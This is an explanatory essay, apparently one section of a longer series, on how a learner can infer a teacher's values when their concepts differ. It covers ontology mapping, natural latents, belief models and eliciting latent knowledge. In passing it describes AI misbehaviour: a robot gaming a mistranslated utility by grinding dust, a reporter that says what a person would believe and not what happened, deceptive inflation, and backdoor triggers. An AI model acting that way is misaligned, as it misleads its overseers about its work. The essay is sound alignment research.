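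Giving the teacher a better view therefore doesn't help, because the teacher lacks a concept. Cederborg and Oudeyer similarly distinguish states the teacher does not see from side effects the teacher "has never considered as a possibility". The problem is hard even if the learner has a written description of both ontologies and does not have to discover the teacher's from data.

### Two descriptions of one flat

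The AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor defines an ontology as four things:

- a set of world states
- the probability of starting in each state
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action
- a rule that gives the probability of each observation in a state

In Taylor's model, an ontology is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) without the reward. The human and the AI have the same actions and observations, and differ only in what they think causes the observations. Her example is a vacuum cleaner that moves along ten squares, each clean or dirty, which makes 10 · 2¹⁰ = 10,240 states. Sucking cleans the current square with probability 0.9, and the sensor shows only that square. A utility function in this ontology might count the clean squares at each step. It can't be applied to a state described by particle counts until someone decides which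 counts make a square clean.

### Values fitted in the learner's concepts

Standard inverse reinforcement learning avoids translating values between ontologies by assuming that the teacher plans in the learner's ontology. Taylor objects that people do not act on preferences about states they have no concept of. If a teacher makes a mistake because their picture of the world is wrong, the learner must either conclude that the teacher wanted the result or explain the mistake with its model of the teacher. A model that predicts such mistakes has to include the teacher's picture of the world, so the learner ends up modelling the teacher's ontology anyway.

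In an example from *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), Alice prefers a bakery's coffee to a fast-food restaurant's, but she can reach the bakery only by walking through an unlocked building. She treats every building as an obstacle, so she goes to the restaurant. Suppose she takes what she thinks is her best option with probability 0.95, and the learner starts with even odds on which coffee she prefers. If the learner assumes she knows she can walk through the building, seeing her choice lowers its probability that she prefers the bakery to 0.05. If it gives her an even chance of knowing, the probability falls only to 0.34.

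Rane and colleagues tested this on small grids with two goals, where some blocks had passages in a lighter blue. Simulated walkers either used the passages or treated each block as solid. In the hardest case, the walker preferred the pink goal but treated the blocks as solid, so it could reach that goal in only one of three grids. A learner that assumed the walker understood the passages was confident in the wrong preference, while one that inferred the walker's concepts and rewards together got the preference right. Among 100 people who watched the same routes, 70 per cent inferred the right preference, compared with at least 98 per cent in the three easier cases. The instructions had told them that some walkers might overlook the passages, so the experiment shows that people can use this explanation when given it, but doesn't show whether they would think of it themselves.

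Their mathematical bound is less informative. It caps the loss from ignoring Alice's concepts at γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² times the largest difference between the real transition probabilities and the ones she plans with, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. The bound is 180 when γ = 0.9, rewards range from −1 to 1, and Alice takes a door for a wall, but no two policies in such a world can differ in value by more than 20.

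A teacher can also be wrong about how actions change the world. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) estimates the teacher's beliefs about this by observing tasks with known rewards and finding the rules under which the teacher's actions would have been nearly optimal. It then uses those rules to interpret the teacher's behaviour on new tasks. The method needs several known tasks, because behaviour on a single task could be explained by a teacher who believes that every action leads straight to the goal.

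On a simulated grid, the method learned accurate rewards from a misguided teacher, but standard inverse reinforcement learning failed. An algorithm that estimated the rewards and the teacher's rules at the same time did much worse. Reddy and colleagues relate this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's work on separating wishes from errors.

### Three ways to plan

Suppose the learner has worked out the teacher's ontology and the utility function the teacher holds in it. Taylor describes three ways to plan with them.

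The robot can **imitate the teacher** by predicting what the teacher would do and doing the same. This doesn't require translating the teacher's values into the robot's concepts, but the robot gains nothing from being able to search through more plans or make better predictions than the teacher.

The robot can **plan in the teacher's ontology**, looking for the plan that should turn out best according to the teacher's picture of the world. It can find solutions that the teacher could check but not discover, such as a seating plan that satisfies dozens of guests. But it ignores everything that only the robot's ontology can predict. For example, Taylor points out that the teacher's ontology might predict that a plan using nanotechnology will do very little.

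**Translate the values.** The robot makes predictions in its own ontology and converts the teacher's utility function to match. The conversion uses an *ontology mapping* φ, which gives the probability φ(t | s) that the learner's state s corresponds to the teacher's state t. The utility of a learner's state is then the expected utility of the teacher's states it maps to:

U_L(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_T(t)

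where the sum runs over the teacher's states. Suppose the teacher values clean air at 1 and dusty air at 0, and φ maps air with fine particles to "clean" with probability 0.7 and to "dusty" with probability 0.3. The air is then worth 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 = 0.7.

The second and third ways can lead to different actions. Suppose the robot can also run a filter that removes the fine particles, with a penalty of 0.2 for noise and electricity.

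| How the robot evaluates the plans | Vacuum only | Vacuum and run the filter |
|---|---|---|
| In the teacher's ontology | **1** | 0.8 |
| With translated values | 0.7 | **0.8** |

In the teacher's ontology, the air is already clean after vacuuming, so running the filter is a waste. A robot using the translated values runs the filter, but it would not if φ mapped the particles to "clean" with probability above 0.8.

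The 0.7 describes how far the word "clean" applies to this air, unlike the probabilities in steps four and five, which describe uncertainty that someone could resolve by looking. If the robot thinks the dust is probably under the rug, someone can lift the rug and find out. But the robot already knows exactly what is in the air, so no measurement will change the 0.7. A designer could instead interpret it as the chance that the teacher would call this air clean after learning about fine particles. In that case, the robot should explain the particles to the teacher and ask whether the air is clean.

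Translated values are averages of the values in the teacher's ontology, so they also cannot be lower than the lowest of those values. If that ontology contains only clean and dusty air, a deadly, odorless gas can be rated no worse than dusty air. Mapping whole histories instead of single states would help if the teacher has a concept of illness, since the robot could then count the illness that the gas later causes.

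Reddy and colleagues tested a compromise between the second and third ways with 12 people playing a lunar landing game. The players steered as if the game ran slower and had weaker gravity than it did. An assistant worked out where each player expected their action to take the craft, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. With the assistant, the players' rate of successful landings rose significantly, and their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

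The assistant used the player's beliefs to infer what the player intended, and its own knowledge to carry that out. It needed no ontology mapping because the player and the assistant both described the craft by its position, speed and tilt. It also only had to look one step ahead, so it never had to judge whether the player's plan was good.

### Matching two models by their predictions

The translation formula does not include a way to find φ. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to calculate it for an agent that replaces its own ontology with a better one. The agent faces an *ontological crisis* if its goal refers to things the new ontology does not contain. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt quantum physics, where atoms are not basic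 objects.

A goal defined by sensor readings would still apply after any change in the agent's concepts. De Blanc rejects this solution because readings are only a proxy for the state of the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the readings.

The method looks for two mappings, φ from the new ontology to the old one and ψ from the old to the new, that let each model simulate the other. To test a pair, it translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the prediction back. The translated prediction should match the one the new model makes directly. The method runs the same test starting from the old model, and also compares the two models' predictions of sensor readings.

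Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the tables of transition probabilities for action x in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ the tables of sensor probabilities. De Blanc's method chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where the sums run over actions and D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences for all starting states. The published formula has an extra mapping in each sensor term, but the accompanying explanation gives the form above.

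In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It can move left or right, and can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believed that the corridor had four cells, but discovers that there are five. The best mapping found was:

| Cell in the new ontology | Cell in the old ontology |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
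| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 0.5 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translated utility is 1 at the new right end and 0 everywhere else, as hoped. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four old cells, the translated utility would be 1 in the fourth new cell and about 0.5 in the middle one.

De Blanc says that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it. This holds at the ends of the corridor, but the new middle cell is recovered only 28 per cent of the time.

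De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It requires finite models with the same sensors and actions, and it becomes impractical to compute for large models. The search can also return a poor mapping, so the corridor result is the best of ten runs.

A more basic problem is that the method considers only how states behave, not what they mean to anyone. Suppose a teacher owns an heirloom vase and an exact copy, and cares which one is on the shelf. Both ontologies have one state for each possibility and an action that swaps the vases, and no sensor can distinguish the two vases. Mapping the heirloom to the copy gets the same perfect score as mapping it to the heirloom, so the robot could end up with the teacher's preference reversed.

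*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a similar difficulty in discussing whether a learner could find such a mapping from people's answers to objective questions. If finding the mapping requires understanding human values, it is unclear how the learner could get that understanding from answers that were deliberately not about values.

### When the learner lacks the teacher's concepts

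The learner may also lack concepts that the teacher has. A human driver considers many features of a road that a self-driving car, with its cameras and distance sensors, does not represent. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) calculated how much such a gap can matter when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

The weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The *teaching risk* ρ is the length of the part of the weight vector that the learner cannot perceive. Suppose a teacher gives a dust-free floor a weight of 0.8 and a fresh smell a weight of 0.6. A robot with no sense of smell has a teaching risk of 0.6, and one that can smell but cannot detect dust has a risk of 0.8.

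Suppose the learner imitates the teacher so well that their discounted feature totals, as the learner perceives them, differ by less than ε. Haug and colleagues prove that the difference in true reward is then less than

ε / σ + ρ · d

Here d is the largest possible distance between the feature totals of two policies. The number σ measures how well the learner's features preserve the differences they register, and equals 1 if the learner simply perceives some features and not others. If d is 5 and the robot exactly matches the teacher's results on dust, its inability to smell can lower the true reward by at most 0.6 · 5 = 3.

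Perfect demonstrations can make matters worse. In one example, five cells in a row have rewards in the proportions −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can perceive only whether it is in the middle cell, and must move at every step. An expert would go right and alternate between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step. To the learner, this looks the same as alternating between the first two cells, which averages −0.75. A teacher who knows about the problem can instead alternate between the middle cell and the one to its right. The learner may still copy this in mirror image, but its average will be −0.25 at worst.

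Haug and colleagues' main remedy is to teach the learner new features. This may mean installing a sensor on a robot or pointing out something a human had overlooked. In each round, their algorithm adds the available feature that most reduces the teaching risk, and the learner then imitates the demonstrations again.

In simulated grids, this worked consistently better than adding features at random. It did slightly worse than testing every feature on a simulated copy of the learner, but that took much longer and required knowing the learner's algorithm. Learners often did well even when the teaching risk was high, so the bound is usually too pessimistic. The method is demanding because the teacher has to know both the true reward and which features the learner lacks. It also does not help with the fine particles, where the teacher lacks the concept.

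The learner in this theorem copies the teacher's results, and has more protection than one that optimises a reward built from its own features. Skalse and Abate cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who show that optimising a reward based on only some of the relevant features can, under certain assumptions, lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes.

### Why an optimiser needs a nearly perfect mapping

Taylor makes a related objection to translating values. An optimiser looks for the outcome with the highest translated utility, so it may choose a bad outcome if even one maps to a very good state. In the flat, φ might correctly treat fine particles as a partial failure but map even finer ones to "clean" with certainty, which would give the robot a reason to grind up the dust.

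The more plans a robot compares, the more likely it is to choose a bad one that the translation overvalues. Suppose one plan in a thousand is bad but has a higher translated value than any good plan. A robot that picks a plan at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing one of these. If it compares 100 random plans and picks the one with the highest translated value, the chance is about 10 per cent, and with 1,000 plans it is 63 per cent. A mapping that is right 99.9 per cent of the time may be adequate for describing the world to a person, but it is not safe for an optimiser to rely on.

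Abstract concepts are likely to be the hardest to map. Taylor's example is human autonomy. The mapping should classify a person the robot has manipulated as having lost autonomy, whatever method the robot used. But a learner may never need the concept of autonomy to predict events, so its ontology may contain nothing that corresponds to it. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers an extreme case in which human concepts have no faithful translation into a system's ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system.

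The robot could translate the predicted results of a plan back into the teacher's ontology and ask for approval. This check may reveal that the robot has misunderstood what the teacher values. But if the mapping between ontologies wrongly translates ground-up dust as "clean air", the teacher will read "clean air" and approve. Taylor considers errors in the mapping more likely than the errors this check would catch.

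Another precaution is to consider several candidate utility functions, including those from different mappings, and accept only plans that are at least as good as shutting down under all of them. This protects the teacher from a harmful plan only if at least one candidate gives that plan lower utility than shutting down.

### Does work on ontologies help to infer goals?

In an exchange with Taylor, Paul Christiano questioned whether ontology mapping was the right problem to work on. He would rather see a credible strategy for the easy goal inference problem, which is inferring a person's goals from unlimited data on their behaviour. He argued that any solution would have to explain human mistakes, including those caused by false beliefs about the world, so it would also deal with differences in ontology. He did not see how solving ontology mapping would help with goal inference.

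Taylor mostly agreed, but gave two reasons to continue. An easier form of ontology mapping could be useful for concrete physical tasks, even if it did not help with learning values, and she saw few promising ways to tackle goal inference directly. Still, she now leaned towards methods that avoid ontology mapping, such as a variant of planning in the teacher's ontology that would use the learner's predictions but not its internal concepts. Christiano replied that the lack of promising approaches was a reason to suspect that the goal inference problem has no well-defined answer, and to avoid any method that depends on solving it. The ways he knew of avoiding goal inference rely on human behaviour alone, so they avoid ontology mapping too.

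He also doubted that planning in the teacher's ontology offers much that imitation does not. Both work well only if people can model the world as well as the learner can, and people who could do that could probably also plan as well as the learner.

They also disagreed about how much a formal ontology can capture. Taylor acknowledged that her definition has only one level of description, whereas people think about dogs, cells and atoms at once. She thought a few researchers could plausibly develop, within a few years, useful models of an agent that pursues a concrete goal, such as making diamonds, while its theory of physics changes. Christiano expected that even a model with several levels would not capture much of human knowledge.

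The experiments by Rane and colleagues and by Reddy and colleagues give Taylor's approach some support, since modelling the teacher's picture of the world corrected the inferred goals. But the learner in Rane's experiments considered only two possible sets of concepts, and the one in Reddy's practised on tasks whose rewards it already knew. Both also assumed that the teacher acts sensibly on their beliefs, which is the part of the problem that Christiano wanted solved first.

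## Can the learner discover concepts that nobody has written down?

The methods of Taylor and de Blanc start from complete descriptions of both ontologies. In practice neither description exists, because teachers can't list all the concepts they use, and a robot controlled by a neural network has large arrays of numbers rather than a list of concepts. Before such a robot can learn how much its teacher wants clean air, it has to learn what "clean air" refers to.

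### What the teacher's values refer to

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that the difficulty arises because people mostly value *latent variables*, which are things that a model of the world includes but that nobody observes directly. For example, people observe the light reaching their eyes and infer latent variables such as trees, cars and moods from it. Someone may want a person who went missing ten years ago to be living a happy life, even if they will never find out whether this is true.

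The inputs to this kind of utility function are hard to specify. They can't be complete physical descriptions of the world, because people had values long before physicists described quantum fields. They can't be the person's own estimates either, because people want others to be happy, not just to look happy. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Convincing this person that the ghosts are happy would not give them what they want, but if ghosts don't exist, an assistant can't make them happy.

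The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do. It also requires defining "correspond" precisely enough for a learner to act on. Until someone solves it, the learner cannot apply the person's values in its own model, and it cannot rely on the person's model instead because that model's predictions may be wrong.

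More feedback does not avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The person gives a low rank to worlds where the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice the genocide when there are no such reports. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news. The person could rank the AI's possible actions instead, but would then have to predict their consequences, and some actions might not fit the person's model of the world. A premodern thinker's model, for example, might have had no way to represent genetic engineering. Observing people's choices can also miss some of their values, because people can care about strangers whose lives none of their choices affect.

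Wentworth describes the person as an ideal reasoner with one model of the world, but real people also set aside concepts they have. Rane and colleagues build on a theory in which people plan with a *construal*, a simplified picture of the task that leaves out some concepts to save effort. A pedestrian who isn't thinking about the bike lane may stand in it while waiting to cross. A learner that assumes the pedestrian is thinking about the bike lane could infer that they want to be hit by a bicycle. Ignoring Alice's picture of the buildings similarly reversed her inferred preference for coffee. If the concepts a teacher uses change from task to task, the learner can't work out the teacher's ontology once and then rely on it.

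### When two models must share a concept

Some latent variables clearly correspond to something in the world. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a version of this idea in *Natural Latents*.

They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Two conditions matter for a latent variable Λ:

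- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. An approximate example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Someone can estimate the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once they know it, the details of one portion give them almost no further information about a distant one.

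Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice can be certain Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Suppose the air in the flat is either clean everywhere or dusty everywhere. Sensors in the kitchen and bedroom each show 1 or 2 at random if the air is clean, and 3 or 4 at random if it is dusty. The teacher's distinction between clean and dusty air is then a natural latent. The robot may describe the same air with thousands of particle counts. If those counts fully explain the correlation between the two readings, they must also determine whether the air is clean. If some set of counts left both possibilities open, a 3 in the kitchen would still rule out a 1 in the bedroom, so the counts would not fully explain the correlation.

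The converse also has a short proof. Bob can use the kitchen reading itself as his latent variable, because someone who knows that reading learns nothing more from seeing it again. So for a guarantee to cover every choice Bob might make, Alice's concept must be recoverable from the kitchen reading alone. The same argument applies to the bedroom reading.

The theorem also has an approximate version. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch has more heads or tails. The majority result is usually the same in both batches, so it is nearly redundant. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority result in the other. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

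Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair, where the answer remains uncertain by about one bit. The average error can therefore be small even if the translation is nearly useless in a few cases, and a robot that compares many plans may well find those cases.

Whether human concepts are natural latents is an open question, and Wentworth and Lorell offer only indirect evidence that they are. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. Neural networks contain a lot of structure that people can interpret, and work by Huh and colleagues (2024) suggests that different networks develop similar internal representations. This evidence makes it plausible that many concepts are widely shared, but Wentworth and Lorell do not test any particular human concept against their two conditions.

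Natural latents do not always exist, even for things a person values. If no observation reveals whether the vase on the shelf is the heirloom or its exact copy, redundancy fails and the theorem gives no guarantee.

A more general difficulty is the assumption that both agents make the same predictions. People want a capable learner largely because it predicts things they can't. The assumption may still hold for ordinary air in an ordinary flat, because Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two parts of the world in question. It is much less likely to hold after the robot has ground the dust into particles the teacher has never heard of.

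Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that some function maps the robot's particle counts to the teacher's "clean". The robot still has to find that function and learn that "clean" refers to this variable rather than another. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have to do both.

### Learning values without listing the concepts

A learner may be able to use such a function without finding it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way for a learner to infer what the teacher values even if nobody can list the teacher's concepts. They extend the human belief model from step four, which required a probability for every pair of a record and a trajectory. They think people are more likely to judge behaviour by its *features*, such as how scary a story is or whether a program works.

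Let λᵢ(τ) be the strength of feature i in trajectory τ, and let bᵢ(o) be the strength the teacher believes it has after observing o. Let rᵢ be how much the teacher likes the feature. The true value of the trajectory and the score the teacher gives the observation are

G(τ) = Σ λᵢ(τ) · rᵢ

G_obs(o) = Σ bᵢ(o) · rᵢ

where both sums run over the features. The same numbers rᵢ appear in both formulas, so the learner can infer them from the teacher's scores and then apply them to what really happened. The teacher's beliefs can be wrong even if they see everything. Someone can read every line of a mathematical proof without being able to tell whether it is correct.

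A simplified version of one of Lang and Forré's examples, with made-up numbers, illustrates this. A teacher scores computer programs. A working program is worth 3, simplicity adds 1, and a security vulnerability subtracts 5. The teacher misses the vulnerability in program B.

| Program | Its features | What the teacher believes | Teacher's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, simple | Works, simple | 4 | 4 |
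| B | Works, vulnerable | Works | 3 | −2 |
| C | Works, vulnerable | Works, vulnerable | −2 | −2 |

Suppose the learner knows what the teacher believes about each program. From A and B it can infer that working is worth 3 and simplicity 1, but it has no evidence about vulnerabilities and might even conclude that they are good. From the score for C it can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5, and then correct the teacher's score for B. A learner that assumed the teacher had understood both B and C would have two scores for the same features, 3 and −2. If it averaged them, it would value such programs at 0.5 and keep writing them.

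Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the teacher's feedback leaves no ambiguity about the true values. This holds whenever the features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the teacher believes they have seen. The teacher can misjudge many cases, as with program B, but must recognise each kind of flaw at least some of the time.

So far, the learner has needed to know the teacher's features and exactly which ones the teacher overlooked. *Covering* relaxes this requirement. A richer model covers the teacher's true model if, whatever values the teacher gives their own features, some choice of values for the richer model's features gives each trajectory the same true value, and each observation the same score, as the teacher's model does. If the richer model is also complete, any values for its features that reproduce the teacher's scores will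 give every trajectory the right value, so the learner doesn't have to find out what the teacher's own features are.

A model covers the teacher's model if each of the teacher's features is a weighted sum of the first model's features. The same weights must work both for what happened and for what the teacher believes happened. This is a linear ontology mapping, but the learner only needs it to exist.

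Adding features can also add ambiguity. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a robot hand moves around a grid of four squares, one of which has a button. The teacher wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care about the grid's orientation. The teacher sees the grid from below and can't tell the top row from the bottom. A model with separate features for every position of the hand and the button covers the teacher's model, but it also allows a reward of 1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its mirror image. The teacher considers the two positions equally likely whatever they see, so these rewards cancel out in every score and the learner can't rule them out. The ambiguity disappears if the learner knows in advance that only presses matter and that the teacher treats mirrored and rotated positions alike.

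To build a covering model in practice, Lang and Forré suggest using a foundation model, a large neural network trained on a wide range of data. The method has four steps:

1. Give the network a full trajectory and use its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, as the features λ.
2. Give what the teacher saw to a version of the network that understands only as much as the teacher does, and use its activations as the beliefs b.
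3. Collect the teacher's scores and find the values r that best predict them from b.
4. Apply the same values r to λ to score full trajectories, and train the learner on these scores.

Some evidence supports the first step. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of a network's activations. *Sparse autoencoders*, which convert activations into features that people can interpret, rely on the same kind of linear relationship. The network also has to be capable enough to recognise the features the teacher cares about. For example, its activations can represent whether a proof is correct only if the network can distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones.

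The second step is harder. If the teacher lacks information but would understand it as well as the network does, the same network can serve for both steps, as long as, while the learner fits r, the network reads only what the teacher saw. This restriction is the only change from ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward function also reads things hidden from the teacher while it learns from their judgements. Reading those hidden things led to deceptive inflation in step four.

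If the teacher also understands less than the network, the designer needs some way to limit the network's understanding. Lang and Forré suggest instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They call the assumption that one of these will work the "most precarious" in their proposal. An instruction might change the network's answers but not its activations. In earlier studies, researchers could sometimes predict from a network's activations whether a statement was true even when the network's output was false. But Binz and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict how people behave in psychology experiments, and found that its activations also helped to predict people's brain activity during the same task. An earlier version would certainly have blind spots, but these might differ from the teacher's.

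Lang and Forré present this as a preliminary proposal and report no experiments. The method could require a lot of feedback. If a network has 4,000 activations that can all vary independently, the learner needs scores for at least 4,000 suitably different cases to determine all their values, unless it can restrict those values in advance. If the teacher compares cases instead of scoring them, the learner can infer scores only up to an added constant. That could distort the values the learner gives to trajectories unless the feature strengths always have the same total, and a network's activations do not.

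### Asking the learner what it knows

A learner may also have information that the teacher would want before judging its work. The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, is about how to obtain it. The knowledge is latent because a network can use it to make predictions without stating it. The report proposes training a *reporter*, an additional component that answers people's questions using the network's internal information.

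Suppose the robot swept the dust under the rug while the teacher was out, and the teacher asks whether the dust is in the bin. A reporter could answer in two ways. A *direct translator* converts the robot's information into the teacher's terms and answers "no". A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from seeing the clean floor and answers "yes".

Training may not favour the direct translator. Suppose people label the answers to 1,000 questions and get 980 right. The direct translator's answers match 980 of the labels, while a human simulator that predicts people's mistakes perfectly matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If the designers discard every question that people might get wrong, the two reporters match the remaining labels equally well. They then differ only on questions that people can't reliably answer, where a reporter is most needed. Experts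 with better instruments can label harder questions correctly, but a reporter could learn to simulate the experts.

When the labels fit both reporters, the result depends on which one training finds more easily. The direct translator needs a mapping from the robot's ontology to the teacher's, and the human simulator needs a model of how people reason. The mapping may be simpler than the model if the ontologies are similar, but it could be far more complicated if they are not. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that a mapping exists for some concepts, but not that it is simple.

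Several experiments have looked for knowledge in a network's activations. Lang and Forré cite Burns and colleagues (2023), Azaria and Mitchell (2023) and Marks and Tegmark (2024), who looked for weighted sums of activations that indicate whether a statement is true. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2023) for other interpretations of such findings. Researchers have used similar methods to predict whether a text is harmful, or whether a hidden trigger has set off harmful behaviour in a network.

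These results suggest that activations can reveal things that a network's answers do not. They are weaker evidence that anyone has built a direct translator, because researchers can check a method only on statements whose truth they know, and for many of those the truth matches common human belief. A more informative test would use questions that researchers can answer but the people who labelled the training data could not. For example, the researchers could hide a camera under the rug in the flat and not tell the labellers. Even a reporter that passed this test might fail on questions that nobody can check with a camera.

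Lang and Forré's method needs a human simulator in its second step, to help the learner work out what the teacher was responding to. The simulator becomes a problem when the learner uses it to describe what actually happened.

### Learning a new concept from the teacher

Teachers who can't list all their concepts in advance may still mention the relevant one when something goes wrong. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that acquires concepts this way. In the paper's example, the learner grows barley, choosing the grain and fertiliser, and knows about soil, rain, yield and protein content. One year, many of the crops come out deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide protects against it. The learner had no concept of fungus and did not know it could apply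 fungicide, and it probably would not have discovered either by planting more barley.

The learner keeps a model of the variables it knows, how they affect one another, and which of them affect its reward. Because it assumes that the reward depends only on the outcome, with no random variation, it can sometimes tell that a concept is missing. If two harvests have the same yield and protein content but different rewards, something else must affect the reward. If its existing concepts do not explain the difference, it asks the expert what else it should care about, and the expert might answer bad publicity.

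Contradictory advice is another clue. Suppose the expert says that pesticide would have been the better choice in one season and the worse choice in another, although the two seasons look identical to the learner. The expert is always right, so the learner infers that the seasons differed in a way it can't yet describe. It asks what the difference was and learns that one season was hot.

The expert introduces at most one new term per message. The number of ways variables could affect one another grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, so several new terms at once would leave the learner with far too many possible models. When the learner hears a new term, it adds the term to its model, changes as little else as it can, and keeps the model as simple as the evidence allows.

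Innes and colleagues tested this in simulations with randomly generated decision problems. In each problem, the learner made one choice, immediately received its reward, and then started afresh. It learned the best policy even when it began without concepts essential to that policy. A version did worse when its model could rule out things the evidence had shown to be possible.

A real teacher's reactions are less consistent than these rewards, which makes missing concepts harder to detect. Suppose the teacher in the flat has a baby who is asleep during cleaning on half the days. The teacher presses plus with probability 0.9 if the baby is awake and 0.2 if the baby is asleep, but the robot has no concept of a sleeping baby. If it cleans once a day, it receives a plus 55 per cent of the time, with no pattern that would distinguish this teacher from one who presses plus at random with that probability.

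Now suppose the robot cleans twice a day, and the baby is either asleep both times or awake both times. The teacher's two reactions on the same day match 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for the random teacher. The robot can tell that something connects the two reactions before anyone has told it about the baby. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the baby's sleep satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because one reaction is not enough to reveal whether the baby is asleep.

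Innes and colleagues assume that once the learner hears a new term, it can observe the corresponding variable from then on. This leaves out one part of the pointers problem, which is how to connect a word to something in the world. A robot in a real flat that had heard the word "asleep" would still need to learn which sounds or camera images indicate that the baby is asleep, perhaps from examples the teacher points out.

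The expert in these simulations also knows every concept that matters, and the learner's vocabulary is always a subset of the expert's. The method therefore doesn't cover the fine-particles case, where the robot has a concept the teacher lacks and the teacher would have to form a preference after hearing about the particles.

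## What counts as success when the teacher has no utility function to find?

The first six steps assume that the teacher has a utility function u*, which assigns a number to every action in every state, including those the teacher has never thought of. The teacher's opinion of fine particles is therefore settled before they hear about them. Step seven drops this assumption. The teacher is now an ordinary person who has no number in their head for air full of fine particles, so they have to form an opinion after learning that the particles exist.

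The learner can't notice the change. Cederborg and Oudeyer argue that by step six nobody could see u* and it no longer influenced anything. That is a slight overstatement, since u* still helped produce the teacher's signals, but a person whose habits produced the same signals without a utility function would look the same to the learner.

A researcher who tests a robot on a simulated teacher writes u* into the program, and can therefore calculate the expected utility of the robot's policy. In step six, this number still exists for a real household, although nobody can see it. In step seven it doesn't exist, so nobody can judge the learner by it. The notation for utility functions and teacher models now describes only hypotheses inside the learner.

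### Every learning algorithm is a guess about the teacher

Cederborg and Oudeyer redefine an interpretation hypothesis as a rule that turns sensor readings into changes of policy. Learning algorithms do this too, so every existing one counts as a hypothesis about teachers, even if its designers didn't think of it that way. For example, copying demonstrations amounts to the hypothesis that demonstrated actions are more likely to be good than random ones. Cederborg adds that no program could contain a perfect interpretation of a human teacher, but some interpretations are less wrong than others.

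Designers who state these assumptions can let the learner test them. Suppose two algorithms use the same scores from a teacher. One works out which results the teacher likes and learns to produce them, so it assumes the teacher scores results. The other moves the policy closer to high-scoring policies, so it assumes the teacher scores technique. They predict different scores for a basketball throw that misses the hoop despite nearly perfect technique. A learner that already knows how to throw can find such cases in its records and keep the algorithm that better predicts the scores.

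One of Cederborg and Oudeyer's architectures spells out how a learner could use the teacher's grimaces, as in step two, to filter out failed demonstrations:

1. The learner picks up a simple task from many demonstrations, even though some of them failed.
2. It goes back through the recorded demonstrations and grades each one with the policy it has learned.
3. It pairs each grade with a camera image of the teacher's face, tries different settings of its face classifier, and keeps the setting that best predicts the grades.
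4. When it learns a harder task, it uses the classifier to decide how far to trust each demonstration.

Suppose the teacher fails in 40 of 100 demonstrations of the simple task. With one setting, the classifier detects a grimace after 30 of the failures and 6 of the successes. With another, it detects raised eyebrows after half of the failures and half of the successes, which doesn't help distinguish them, so the learner keeps the first setting. On a harder task, the teacher fails in 80 of 100 demonstrations. If grimaces follow the same proportions of failures and successes as before, discarding the demonstrations with a grimace leaves 20 failures and 18 successes, which raises the share of successes from 20 to 47 per cent.

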